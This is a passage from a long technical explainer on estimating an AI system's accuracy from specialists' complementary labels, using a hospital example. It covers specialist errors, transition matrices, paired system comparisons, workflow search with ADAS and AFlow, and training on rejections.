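The method's best result was on Medical Abstracts. The rejections alone gave an accuracy estimate of 68.8 percent for the model, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Each rejection provided about 11 times as much information as one did for the original company reports, because there were only five options and the model was usually right, and there were about 19 times as many rejections. Combining them with the true labels reduced the standard error to 0.7 points,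 about what 1,700 more true labels would have achieved.

Yin and colleagues don't give a whole-benchmark accuracy for these tests, so the best available check is to compare the estimates from the two kinds of label. The estimate from the rejections was 1.6 points lower than the estimate from the true labels on Medical Abstracts and 4.9 points higher on the extended company reports. Chance could explain both differences. Some industries and disease groups were much more common than others in these data, and the agreement between the estimates supports the claim that this imbalance doesn't bias the estimate from rejections when the draw is random.

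A hospital planning its own test should consider the number of options and the likely accuracy before taking encouragement from any of these results. With four specialties and a system that is right 80 percent of the time, its test would be closer to Medical Abstracts than to the company reports. It would still need about 6,900 rejections to bring the standard error down to 0.9 points, from 2.7 points with the 750 rejections in the running example.

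### No test with real specialists

Yin and colleagues' experiments show that the correction works about as the mathematics predicts when a computer supplies perfect labels. The tests could reveal a mistake in the algebra or the code but not a problem with the specialists, because no analyst or doctor answered a question. They therefore don't show that feedback from "sector analysts or highly-specialized doctors" makes accurate evaluation possible, as the paper's introduction says.

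The published tests don't show how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease or decline to answer, whether two cardiologists would agree on where their field ends, or how long a rejection takes. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to rule out one option, 1,000 answers would take more than 330 hours of expert time, and the case for using many weak labels would depend on whether someone was willing to pay for them.

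The choice of small models from 2025 is a less serious limitation, because the same correction applies to any model.

Yin and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can repeat the calculations. They warn that exact replication may become impossible as OpenAI updates or retires its models, although anyone could test the estimates on another model's answers. Their slides for the 2026 conference summarise the same experiments and mention no human trial. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the method with real specialists, or an independent replication. The researchers' experiments on improving AI systems with complementary labels also relied on simulated specialists.

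Research on training with complementary labels had a similar gap for several years. When Wang and colleagues collected such labels from crowdworkers, they noted that earlier evaluations had used only synthetic labels and that nobody knew how realistic the usual assumptions were. Their crowdworkers sorted everyday pictures, so the results can't replace a test with doctors.

A hospital could run a proper trial using old cases that were hard at the time but have since been settled by a biopsy or the later course of the illness. Each case would go to one specialist at random, and the specialist and the AI system would both see only the information available before the diagnosis. The hospital could then compare the accuracy estimated from the specialists' answers with the system's real accuracy. With 1,000 cases, four specialties and a system that is right about 80 percent of the time, the standard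 error would be at most 1.9 percentage points, so the hospital could probably detect a bias of five points or more.

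## How wrong or non-random labels distort the result, and how to detect it

Even when cases are routed to specialists at random, a specialist can still answer wrongly. Yin and colleagues' proof that their estimate is unbiased assumes that every rejection is correct. They mention that biased answers, uncertain answers and overlapping fields may come up in practice. They suggest that other researchers' methods could handle these problems, but they don't test those methods.

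Nobody has measured how much real specialists' mistakes would change the estimate, so the hospital figures are calculations from the running example, with a system whose true accuracy is 80 percent.

### Rejecting the right option

Suppose each specialist wrongly rejects their own option 10 percent of the time (r = 10 percent) and never confirms a wrong one. Of the 1,000 cases, 250 go to the right specialist, who wrongly rejects 25. The system answered 20 of those 25 correctly, and each of the 20 is counted as a hit. Adding the 50 genuine hits gives 70 hits in 775 rejections, which the usual correction converts into an accuracy of 72.9 percent.

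Twenty wrong labels do this much damage because the correction counts every hit as three mistakes. To find the effect in general, let e be the share of rejections that strike the right option. A question reaches the right specialist with probability 1/K, and that specialist rejects the option with probability r. It reaches one of the others with probability (K − 1)/K, and they reject with probability 1 − s, where s is the false confirmation rate. This gives:

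e = r/[r + (1 − s)(K − 1)]

A hit can now happen in two ways. The specialist may strike the right option when the system chose it, which has probability e × A. Or the specialist may strike a wrong option when the system chose that one, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − A)/(K − 1). Adding the two, multiplying by K − 1 and subtracting the result from one gives the estimate the hospital should expect:

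A + e(1 − KA)

With r = 10 percent and K = 4, e is about 3.2 percent and the estimate falls by 7.1 points. The formula assumes that specialists are no more likely to be wrong on the cases the system gets wrong than on the cases it gets right.

The distortion is zero for a system that is right as often as random guessing (A = 1/K), and it grows as the system improves. A perfect system would produce 25 hits in 775 rejections, for an estimate of 90.3 percent. In general, a perfect system's estimate is only about 1 − r. The hospital therefore can't use rejections to certify that a system is more reliable than the specialists' own rejections, because an estimate of 90 percent could result from the system's mistakes or the specialists'.

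More labels don't solve this problem. With 100 times as many cases, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points, but the estimates would cluster around 72.9 percent instead of 80.

### Confirming the wrong option

Even a low rate of false confirmations is a problem, because most questions go to the wrong specialist. If s is 5 percent, the hospital gets about 38 false confirmations from the 750 questions that should have been answered no. It also gets 250 true ones, so 13 percent of its confirmations are false. With sixteen options and the same s, fifteen questions in sixteen go to the wrong specialist, and 43 percent of the confirmations are false.

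The system rarely chooses the option that a specialist has wrongly confirmed, so most of these false labels lower its score. On the confirmed cases, its score would fall from 80 percent to about 70 percent with four options and about 46 percent with sixteen. With sixteen options, false labels would stay below a tenth of all confirmations only if the hospital's specialists wrongly confirmed fewer than about 0.7 percent of the cases outside their field.

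False confirmations slightly reduce the number of rejections, but if they are unrelated to the system's mistakes, the remaining rejections are still a fair sample and give an estimate of 80 percent on average. False rejections reduce the number of confirmations without making the remaining ones wrong.

### When specialists and the system make the same mistakes

Experts and the system may make the same mistake on a difficult case. Suppose every case has one look-alike option, and the specialist for that option wrongly confirms it 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that the system chooses the look-alike whenever it is wrong.

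The hospital sends 250 questions to look-alike specialists and gets 75 false confirmations. The system had chosen the look-alike in 50 of those 250 cases, which should have produced 50 hits, but the specialists wrongly confirm 15 of those choices. The hospital therefore sees only 35 hits in 675 rejections and estimates an accuracy of 84.4 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent.

In this example, the hospital could detect the problem from the confirmations. The system matches 200 of the 250 true confirmations and 15 of the 75 false ones, a score of only 66 percent. But suppose the specialists make the same mistakes as the system on exactly the 200 cases it gets wrong. The right specialist always says no to these cases, and the look-alike specialist always says yes. The hospital would then get 250 confirmations that all match the system's answers and 750 rejections that never rule out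 its answer, so both estimates would be 100 percent.

This extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible if doctors and the system have learned the same outdated rule. The estimate from specialists' answers measures how often the system agrees with them, which equals its accuracy only if the specialists are right.

### What crowdworkers got wrong

The best evidence on how people choose complementary labels comes from *CLImage*, a picture-labelling study by Wang and colleagues. They built four data sets from pictures with known labels, two with ten classes and two with twenty. Three crowdworkers labelled each picture. Each worker saw a new random set of four classes and picked one that did not fit the picture. Workers earned three cents per ten pictures.

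The workers' error rates of 2.80 to 5.19 percent are less impressive than they sound, because a worker who picked at random would be wrong only 10 percent of the time with ten classes and 5 percent with twenty.

In one of the ten-class sets, the error rate was 3.93 percent. The right class was among the four on display only 40 percent of the time, so the workers ruled it out in about one in ten of the cases where they could have done so. If the other rejections were spread evenly, the formula above shows what this would do to an evaluation. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the expected estimate is:

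0.90 + 0.0393 × (1 − 10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.59

A perfect system would score about 65 percent. The hospital shouldn't treat these figures as a forecast, because its specialists answer a different question. With random routing and ten options, only one question in ten concerns the right option. For 3.93 percent of all rejections to be false, specialists would have to reject their own option in about 37 percent of the cases where it is right.

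Wang and colleagues also found that wrong labels made training much less effective. One standard method reached 64 percent accuracy on pictures from ten classes with perfect, evenly spread complementary labels, but only 35 percent with the workers' labels. As the researchers removed more of the wrong labels, accuracy rose towards 64 percent. The workers' preferences for ruling out certain classes had little effect on the best accuracy, but made some models more likely to overfit, or learn quirks of the training data.

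Ishida and colleagues had proposed choosing between versions of a model without true labels, and Wang and colleagues tested this on the workers' answers. For each of ten training methods, they chose among five learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each training step. They made each choice in three ways: by estimating the error rate from complementary labels, by scoring how well the model predicted which class people would rule out, and by using an equal number of true labels.

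True labels usually led to a better model. The researchers write that the gap in test accuracy could be "nearly 5%", though their results include a gap of 5.3 points. Both figures use the better-performing of the two complementary-label scores. The error-rate estimate, a general form of the hospital's formula, sometimes did worse. For one method, it led to a model with 12.6 percent accuracy, while true labels led to one with 23.2 percent.

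Some of this gap is probably due to chance. The researchers held back a tenth of the training pictures for these choices, or 5,000 in the data set with the 3.93 percent error rate. Even if every rejection had been correct and the rejections evenly spread, the accuracy estimate for a model that is right 35 percent of the time would have had a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, making it hard to choose between similar models.

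### Checks without an answer key

The hospital can look for mistakes by counting the yeses and comparing its two estimates. If the specialists are right and the draw is random, the share of yeses should be 1/K, and the confirmations and rejections should give about the same estimate of the system's accuracy. The table shows the expected results for a system that is right 80 percent of the time when there are four options.

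| Specialists' mistakes | Share of yeses | Estimate from confirmations | Estimate from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% false rejections | 22.5% | 80% | 72.9% |
| 5% false confirmations | 28.8% | 70.4% | 80% |
| 30% of look-alikes confirmed | 32.5% | 66.2% | 84.4% |
| 15% false rejections and 5% false confirmations | 25% | 69% | 69% |
| Same mistakes as the system | 25% | 100% | 100% |

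With 1,000 questions, the number of yeses should be between about 223 and 277 in 95 percent of repetitions. A false rejection rate of 10 percent lowers the expected number to 225, so the hospital would notice the errors less than half the time. It would notice a false confirmation rate of 5 percent about three times in four.

An unusual number of yeses doesn't show what caused it. A missing option also lowers the number, as in the earlier example where endocrinology wasn't on the list, and overlapping fields raise it. The hospital can narrow down the cause by looking at each specialist separately. If its records suggest that a tenth of its patients have heart disease, but the cardiologist says yes to a quarter of her randomly chosen cases, she may be claiming cases that belong to other specialists.

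The same check works when a question names several options. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Stochastic Labels*, proposed showing annotators a few randomly chosen classes and letting them pick the right one or answer "None". If they see three classes out of ten, the right one should be among them 30 percent of the time, so about 70 percent of answers should be "None". A higher share would suggest that annotators are missing the right class or that it isn't one of the ten.

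The two accuracy estimates will usually differ a little by chance. In the running example, a gap of up to about 7 points is normal, so the estimates of 82 percent from confirmations and 80 percent from rejections agree well. If the estimate from rejections is much lower than the one from confirmations, the hospital should suspect false rejections. A much lower estimate from confirmations suggests false confirmations.

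### Mistakes that cancel out

Both checks can miss serious mistakes. In the fifth row of the table, 15 percent false rejections remove 37.5 yeses on average, and 5 percent false confirmations add the same number. The share of yeses therefore stays at exactly 25 percent, and the two estimates agree at 69 percent, which is 11 points too low. Random mistakes cancel out in this way whenever r = (K − 1)s.

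This can happen naturally if each specialist works out which of the four options they would choose and says yes only when shown that option. If they all choose equally well and spread their wrong choices evenly, the false yeses replace the missing true ones. The earlier calculation for experts who are right on 65 percent of GPQA's science questions gave r = 35 percent and s of about 12 percent, which fits this pattern. With such experts, a system that is right 80 percent of the time would get about 54 percent on both estimates, yet the share of yeses would look the same as with error-free labels.

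Mistakes can also make one estimate accurate by luck. In the look-alike example, the accuracy estimated from rejections is 84.4 percent. If the right specialists also rejected about 5.5 percent of their own cases, the extra hits would bring this estimate back to 80 percent, while the estimate from confirmations would still be about 66 percent. The hospital shouldn't trust an estimate just because it matches expectations.

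### Second opinions and cases with known answers

Asking two specialists in the same field about the same case can reveal some of these hidden mistakes, because specialists who made no mistakes would never disagree. If r is 15 percent and s is 5 percent, and the two make their mistakes independently, they should disagree in about 13.5 percent of cases. The hospital would see about 27 disagreements among 200 cases with two opinions, even though the share of yeses looked normal.

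With a third opinion to settle disagreements, the false rejection rate would fall to about 6 percent and the false confirmation rate to 0.7 percent. This would reduce the bias, raising the estimate based on rejections from 69 percent to about 76 percent and the estimate based on confirmations from 69 percent to about 78 percent. But the hospital would need about 2.1 questions per case, so 1,000 questions would cover only about 470 cases, and the standard error would be larger.

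Rechecking only the hits takes much less work. In the example with 10 percent false rejections and no false confirmations, the hospital would send 70 cases to a second specialist in the same field, who would correctly overturn about 18 of the 20 false hits. Setting those 18 cases aside would leave 52 hits in 757 rejections, for an accuracy of 79.4 percent. However, rechecking hits can only correct mistakes that count against the system. If the hospital suspects that specialists are also claiming look-alike cases, it should recheck a random sample of confirmations.

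Second opinions don't help when specialists share a misconception. To detect one, the hospital needs cases with reliable answers from another source, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness. It could mix 400 of these, unmarked, into the ordinary questions, sending 100 to the right specialist and 300 to the others. A quarter of the correct answers would then be yes, as usual, so specialists couldn't identify the test cases from the proportion of yes answers.

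If r is 10 percent and s is 5 percent, the first 100 cases would measure r with a standard error of 3 points and the other 300 would measure s with one of about 1.3. The hospital can use these rates to calculate e and correct the estimate from its rejections:

corrected accuracy = (estimate − e)/(1 − Ke)

When r is 10 percent and s is zero, this formula turns 72.9 percent back into 80. But an error of 3 points in r changes the corrected result by about 2.4 points. With this uncertainty included, the corrected result has a standard error of about 4.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the correction.

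The known cases also have to be as difficult as the rest. If specialists wrongly reject 4 percent of the known cases but 10 percent of the rest, the corrected estimate will be about 76 percent. Old cases with a clear diagnosis are easy to find but may be the least useful, because they may include few of the look-alikes that cause mistakes.

### Correcting for uneven rejections

Even specialists who make no mistakes can give a misleading result if the hospital doesn't draw them with equal probability. Suppose cardiology and infectious disease are look-alikes, and so are oncology and neurology. A receptionist chooses the specialist for each case partly by symptoms, so 40 percent of rejections rule out the look-alike of the right option and 30 percent rule out each of the other two. If all the system's mistakes are look-alikes, specialists will rule out its answers too often, and the usual correction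 will give an accuracy of 76 percent instead of the true 80.

A *transition matrix* records this kind of imbalance. Its rows are the options that could be right, and its columns are the options that could be ruled out. Each entry gives the probability that a rejection rules out the column's option when the row's option is right. With random routing and perfect specialists, a four-option matrix has zeros on the diagonal and one third everywhere else.

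Yu, Liu and colleagues introduced this approach in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) because people don't choose evenly among the wrong answers. For example, someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs is more likely to label a meerkat "not a monkey" than "not a prairie dog". They set the diagonal of their matrix to zero, which assumes that nobody rejects the right answer. Wang and colleagues used the diagonal of their matrices to record how often workers rejected the right answer.

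To estimate accuracy, the hospital inverts the matrix, which reverses the effect of the uneven draw. In the receptionist example, inverting it gives these adjusted penalties:

- 3.25 mistakes if the specialist rules out the system's answer.
- 0.75 if the specialist rules out the look-alike of the system's answer.
- −0.5 if the specialist rules out either of the other two options.

The average of these penalties is an unbiased estimate of the error rate. For a right answer, for example, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. With an even draw, the same calculation gives the usual penalties of three for a hit and zero for anything else. But the correction makes the estimate less precise. With 750 rejections, the standard error would be 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for an even draw.

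Some matrices can't be inverted. Suppose the receptionist sends half of the cases that end in a rejection to the look-alike specialist and a quarter to each of the other two. Each pair of look-alikes then receives half of the rejections, whichever pair contains the right answer. If the four fields are equally common, a system that is wrong 20 percent of the time and always chooses the look-alike when it is wrong produces the same pattern of rejections as one that is wrong 40 percent of the time and divides its mistakes evenly between the two options in the other pair. No formula based on the rejections could distinguish 80 percent accuracy from 60 percent.

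The hospital also needs cases whose correct class is known to estimate the matrix. Yu and colleagues suggest using a small set of clear examples, such as ten per class. They first train a model on all the complementary labels to predict which class an annotator will rule out, then use its predictions for the clear examples to fill in the matrix. According to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, existing work often uses only two to five known examples per class.

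A hospital that only counted specialists' answers would need more examples. With ten rejected cancer cases, its estimate of the share the cardiologist rejected would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Clear examples also help only if people label difficult cases in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested this for pictures by replacing the workers' labels with random draws from the matrix, which barely changed the accuracy of most trained models. Nobody has done the same test with specialists and difficult medical cases.

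Yu and colleagues train a model without inverting the matrix. They multiply the model's predicted probabilities by the matrix and compare the result with the labels people gave. In one experiment, this worked well even with a matrix that had no inverse. On one of Wang and colleagues' twenty-class picture sets, using the real matrix instead of assuming an even spread raised accuracy from 8 to 20 percent. With a training method based on the inverse, the real matrix reduced accuracy on three of the four data sets. The researchers had calculated the real matrix from known labels, which suggests that inversion can reduce accuracy even when the matrix is correct. The hospital can't use Yu and colleagues' approach to avoid the inverse, because it is estimating the accuracy of an existing system instead of training one.

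### A separate rate for each specialist

The hospital may not need to estimate a full matrix if the imbalance comes only from how often it asks each specialist. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) models this situation. Annotators consider each option separately, so a case may receive no rejections, one or several. Each option has its own rejection rate, but the cases that receive a given rejection must be a random sample of all the cases to which it correctly applies (the *selected-completely-at-random* assumption).

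For right-or-wrong scoring, their formula simplifies to a calculation the hospital can do by hand. The hospital first finds the share of the cardiologist's rejections in which the system answered "cardiology". If her rejections are a random sample of the non-cardiac cases, this is also the share of all non-cardiac cases that the system wrongly calls cardiac. Multiplying it by the share of patients without heart disease gives the amount these mistakes add to the overall error rate. The hospital then does the same for the other three specialties and adds up the results.

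Suppose 70 percent of the patients have cancer and 10 percent fall under each of the other fields. Each expert is supposed to judge 250 randomly chosen cases, but the neurologist has time for only 100 of hers.

| Specialist | Patients outside the field | Rejections | Hits | Contribution to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 90% | 225 | 10 | 4 points |
| Oncologist | 30% | 75 | 10 | 4 points |
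| Neurologist | 90% | 90 | 10 | 10 points |
| Infectious-disease specialist | 90% | 225 | 5 | 2 points |

The contributions add up to an error rate of 20 percent, so the estimated accuracy is 80 percent. The usual correction would give 82.9 percent, because it treats the 35 hits in 615 rejections alike and doesn't account for the neurologist's missing answers.

The hospital doesn't need any known cases for this calculation, but it needs the share of patients in each field. If the specialists are reliable, the hospital can estimate these shares from their yes-or-no answers, since the oncologist should say yes to about 70 percent of a random sample. A moderate mistake in the shares may matter little. If the hospital believed that 60 percent of the patients had cancer and divided the rest equally among the other fields, its estimate would be 79.3 percent. In Wang, Ishida and colleagues' training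 experiments, small errors in the shares also did little harm, but large ones reduced accuracy.

When only rejections are available, the researchers suggest estimating the shares with methods for separating mixed data, which need an additional assumption. Wang and colleagues return to the model in their 2026 review, *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, and still consider this assumption less demanding than collecting known examples for a transition matrix.

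The model allows for specialists who answer different numbers of questions, but not for wrong rejections. It also doesn't cover a cardiologist who answers only the easy cases, because her rejections aren't a random sample of the cases outside her field. For the same reason, the neurologist's 100 cases have to be chosen at random from her 250.

In training tests with simulated labels, the method was the most accurate in 39 of 40 comparisons. With the crowdworkers' labels for pictures in twenty classes, it reached about 20 percent accuracy, while none of the nine alternatives exceeded about 8 percent. The researchers say these labels are too complex to fit any of the usual assumptions, and some are wrong. The result is encouraging for training, but it doesn't show that the formula would estimate accuracy correctly from such labels.

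### Making labels uneven on purpose

Uneven labels can be useful, and *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices* argues that researchers should create them deliberately when there are many classes. With 100 classes, a rejection chosen at random leaves 99 possible answers. Suppose instead that a researcher allows only four rejections for each class, so that a picture of a bird, for example, can only be labeled "not a truck" or one of three others. Each rejection would then be available for only about four classes on average, so "not a truck" would be strong evidence that the picture belonged to one of those classes.

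This version requires knowing the right class before choosing which class to reject. In the practical version, an AI model groups similar pictures, and each group gets four randomly chosen classes. A second AI model then looks at each picture and picks one of the four that doesn't fit. Compared with an older method that uses evenly spread labels, this raised accuracy after training from 6 to 46 percent on a set of pictures with 100 classes and from 4 to 32 percent on one with 200.

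The information-based explanation is less conclusive than these results. The study calculates a minimum error rate for any model trained on the labels and shows that more informative labels lower this minimum. But a lower minimum doesn't guarantee that a trained model will make fewer mistakes.

Uneven labels can therefore help a training method that accounts for the unevenness and harm one that assumes an even spread. In Wang, Ishida and colleagues' tests, one older method reached 88 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when the labels were evenly spread, but 66 percent when they were uneven.

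These findings concern training, and the annotators in the 2026 study were AI models. A hospital using the same design to test a system would ask about only four options for each group of similar cases. If the system's most common mistake in a group was not one of those four, that mistake would never produce a hit. The hospital would need cases with known answers to estimate the matrix, and even then the matrix might have no inverse.

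## Using the labels to compare and improve systems

The hospital can reuse its labels to score a second AI system on the same cases. Suppose the second system gives the ruled-out answer in 65 of the 750 rejected cases, compared with 50 for the first. After the usual correction, its estimated accuracy is 74 percent, 6 points below the first system's 80 percent.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

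The two estimates have standard errors of 3.1 and 2.7 points. If they came from separate sets of cases, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance. But both systems answered the same cases, so the hospital can compare them case by case, which is called a *paired comparison*.

Suppose both systems gave the ruled-out answer in the same 30 cases. Those hits lower both estimates equally, and cases in which neither system produced a hit lower neither. The gap therefore depends only on the cases in which exactly one system produced a hit. There are 20 of these for the first system and 35 for the second. If a and b are the two counts and n is the number of rejections, the formulas are:

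gap = (K − 1)(b − a)/n

standard error = [(K − 1)/n] × √[a + b − (b − a)²/n]

For the hospital, the gap is 3 × 15/750, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.0 points. Without pairing, the hospital would need nearly twice as many labels for the same precision.

The totals of 50 and 65 hits aren't enough to calculate the standard error of the difference between the two systems. It would be 1.5 points if the second system repeated all 50 of the first system's hits, and 4.3 points if the two shared none. The hospital should therefore keep each system's answer to every case.

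A gap of 6 points with a standard error of 3.0 is borderline statistically significant. The normal approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 11.8 points, which just excludes zero. But an exact test narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold, because a fair coin tossed 55 times would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 20 about 6 percent of the time.

Suppose that, among the 250 confirmed cases, only the first system is right on 30 and only the second is right on 15. That is also a gap of 6 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Weighting the two gaps by their precision keeps the estimate at 6 points and lowers the standard error to about 2.0, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

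Bootstrapping is another way to get the interval. *ADIAS* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems automatically, resampled its test tasks many times and calculated the difference between its method and the strongest competitor each time. The resulting 95 percent intervals were entirely above zero on all three benchmarks. A hospital could do the same with its cases, as long as it kept both systems' answers to each case together.

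A comparison can also rank two systems correctly despite some specialist mistakes that would distort a single estimate. If specialists wrongly reject their own option 10 percent of the time, regardless of what the systems answered, the two estimates fall to about 73 and 68 percent. The gap shrinks from 6 points to about 5, but the better system still scores higher. But if specialists tend to make the same mistakes as one system, that system has an unfair advantage.

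A hospital that only wants to choose between two systems, and has no labels yet, can skip the cases in which the systems agree, because those can't affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose the systems disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases, with only the first right in 120, only the second right in 60 and neither right in 20. For each of these cases, the hospital could ask the specialist who covers the first system's answer whether it is right and, after a no, ask the specialist who covers the second system's answer. That would take 280 questions and estimate the gap with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 2.0 for 1,000 randomly routed questions.

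### Searching for a better workflow

A developer who can compare systems can also improve one by generating variants and keeping the best. Yin and colleagues tried this with two existing search methods, using complementary labels in place of an answer key. In both methods, a language model redesigns a *workflow* (a sequence of calls to a language model and the instructions for each call) without changing the model being called.

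*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduces the first method, ADAS. A language model reads an archive of earlier workflows and their scores, describes a new idea and writes the code for it. The model reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, then tests it on a validation set, the cases set aside for choosing between designs. If the code fails, the model tries up to five times to repair it. The workflow and its score then go into the archive, and the next round begins.

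The second method, *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), arranges complete workflows in a tree. In each round, the program picks an existing workflow, usually favouring high scores, and a language model modifies that workflow's code or instructions. The program scores the new version and records whether the change helped, so that later rounds can reuse successful changes and avoid failed ones.

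Yin and colleagues ran both methods on GPQA, multiple-choice MATH problems and Medical Abstracts. They used two versions of the score, the raw avoidance rate and the accuracy estimate obtained by correcting it. Each search kept the workflow with the best validation score, and they then measured that workflow's accuracy on separate test questions. The table shows the results in percent.

| Benchmark | Validation cases | Test cases | ADAS, raw score | ADAS, corrected score | AFlow, raw score | AFlow, corrected score |
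|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88 | 458 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 120 | 800 | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 120 | 800 | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

They report that both methods beat seven workflows designed by people, including step-by-step reasoning, debate between models and repeated self-correction. But they give only the better of each method's two scores here, and they don't explain clearly how they chose it. If they chose by test accuracy, each search method had two chances to beat the workflows designed by people.

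### Why the correction can't change the ranking

Neither version of the score was consistently better. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to noise. The correction multiplies the score's variance by (K − 1)², which they say harms the search when the signal is weak, as on GPQA.

The correction increases the noise and the signal by the same factor. Suppose two workflows avoid the ruled-out answer in 84 and 80 percent of GPQA cases. Their corrected accuracies are 52 and 40 percent. The gap has tripled from 4 points to 12, but so has its standard error, so the evidence that the first workflow is better is as strong as before. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) had already proved the equivalent result for training a classifier. The estimated error rate is a constant multiple of the share of cases in which the classifier gives the ruled-out answer,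 so the same classifier minimises both.

The MATH results are also evidence against the noise explanation. At the accuracies in the table, the corrected score has a standard error of about 6.5 points on MATH and about 10 on Medical Abstracts. If noise were the problem, the correction should have done less harm on MATH than on Medical Abstracts. Instead, ADAS did 3.9 points worse with the correction on MATH and 6.2 points better with it on Medical Abstracts.

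On the same set of workflows, both scores would have ranked the same one first, apart from ties. So the searches must have produced different workflows, either by chance or because they used the size of the score as well as the ranking.

AFlow does use the size of the difference between scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, it gives every candidate workflow an equal chance in 20 percent of its selections and weights each one by exp[0.4 × (score − best score)] in the rest. Suppose two candidates' avoidance rates differ by 3 points. If the program records scores as percentages, it picks the better candidate 71 percent of the time with the raw score and 88 percent with the corrected score. If it records them as fractions, the figures are 50 and 51 percent. The correction can therefore make the search concentrate more on the workflow with the highest score so far, but a developer could get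 the same effect by changing the 0.4.

In ADAS, the language model reads the scores, and it may respond differently to a workflow marked 80 percent than to the same workflow marked 40 percent. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that what the model reads matters. In that study, giving the designing model a cumulative archive of earlier workflows led to worse results than an alternative called parallel context.

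Chance could explain much of the rest. If we treat the test scores as independent, the 4.8-point difference on GPQA is only about 1.5 standard errors. The differences for ADAS on MATH and Medical Abstracts are each more than two standard errors, so the choice of test questions is less likely to explain them. But a language model writes different workflows each time a search runs, and Yin and colleagues don't say how much the results would vary between searches. Running ten searches with each score would give a much better idea of whether the correction matters.

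### Why the winner looks better than it is

The small validation sets make it hard to find the best workflow. With 88 GPQA cases, four options and an accuracy of 47 percent, the corrected score has a standard error of about 12 points, and a single hit changes it by 3.4 points. AFlow repeated each validation run three times, which reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers but not from randomness in which options were ruled out.

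A search then picks the highest of many noisy scores, which is likely to be too high. Suppose it tries 25 workflows that are all right 47 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the best would appear to be right about 71 percent of the time. But all the workflows are scored against the same rejections, so they share some of the error. If they shared half the error variance, the best would still appear about 17 percentage points better than it was.

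Such a search can make some progress, because better workflows are slightly more likely to win. Suppose the true accuracies of the 25 workflows have a standard deviation of 3 points. Under the same assumption about shared error, picking the winner by rejections would improve accuracy by about 2 points on average, compared with nearly 4 points using the same number of true labels and 6 points if the best workflow were always picked.

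The winner's validation score is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate test questions. A hospital could likewise use 500 of its 1,000 cases for the search and the other 500 for a final test. If that test combined confirmations and rejections, its standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points for a system that is right 80 percent of the time.

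It should also divide the cases at random. The original AFlow runs a blank workflow five times and keeps the validation questions whose scores vary most. With complementary labels, this would favour cases where a specialist happened to rule out an answer the system sometimes gives, so the wrong options would no longer be equally likely to be ruled out. Yin and colleagues avoided this step by using the same validation set for AFlow as for ADAS.

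### What a control would show

A search may find a good workflow without learning from the score. Language models can already produce many useful designs, and trying 25 designs may turn up several that beat a simple baseline. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the archive also began with the human-designed workflows, so the search had good designs to build on.

A researcher could test how much the complementary labels contributed by running the same search with meaningless scores, for example by shuffling the scores among the workflows. Another search with true labels would show how much accuracy is lost by using the weaker labels. Yin and colleagues describe neither control, although they had the answer keys and could have run both without any specialists. Their results show that a search guided by complementary labels can end with a good workflow, but they don't show that the labels were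 the reason.

The researchers also offer another kind of evidence by describing the best workflows for Medical Abstracts. The ADAS workflow first lists the key medical principles in a text, then passes the list to a separate classifier. The AFlow workflow writes a structured review, generates several answers and picks the most consistent one. The researchers conclude that complementary labels shaped how the systems make decisions.

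But these designs could easily have come from something other than the complementary labels. AFlow starts with ready-made components for reviewing answers and combining several of them. When Hu and colleagues used true labels on a set of visual puzzles, their search also produced a workflow that generated several answers, refined them and combined the best. A search with shuffled scores might well have produced something similar.

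### Training a model on rejections

A developer can also train the model by adjusting its parameters to reduce a penalty on the training cases. The obvious penalty is the unbiased one from the accuracy calculation, but Ishida and colleagues found that training can push it below zero without making the model more accurate.

Chou and colleagues explain why this happens even though the formula is right on average. In a test, the model stays the same and the average is over many cases it hasn't been fitted to. In training, the model changes to fit a fixed set of cases and labels, and each case has only one ruled-out option, so the positive and negative penalties that would balance over all possible rejections no longer do.

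They demonstrated this by training models on pictures with true labels, with one fixed complementary label per picture, and with a new complementary label per picture on every pass through the data. With fixed labels, the average penalty fell far below zero. With new labels on each pass, it fluctuated but didn't stay negative. A hospital can't use this remedy, because it would have to ask another specialist on every pass and would soon know most of the diagnoses.

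The fixed labels also make each training step unreliable. The *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters the penalty most. The unbiased penalty gives the correct gradient on average over all the options that could have been ruled out, but the gradient from a single rejection often points in a very different direction from the gradient from the true label.

Chou and colleagues therefore recommend accepting some bias to make training steps steadier. One penalty of this kind is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the ruled-out option. If the model assigns cardiology 70 percent and the cardiologist rejects the case, the penalty is 1.20. The penalty approaches zero as p does, and it is never negative.

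On a set of photographs, the average squared distance from the true-label gradient was about 250 times smaller with this penalty than with the unbiased one. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because a gradient close to zero would also do well on this measure. Comparing the gradients' directions gives better evidence, and the biased penalties were also closer to the true-label gradient in direction.

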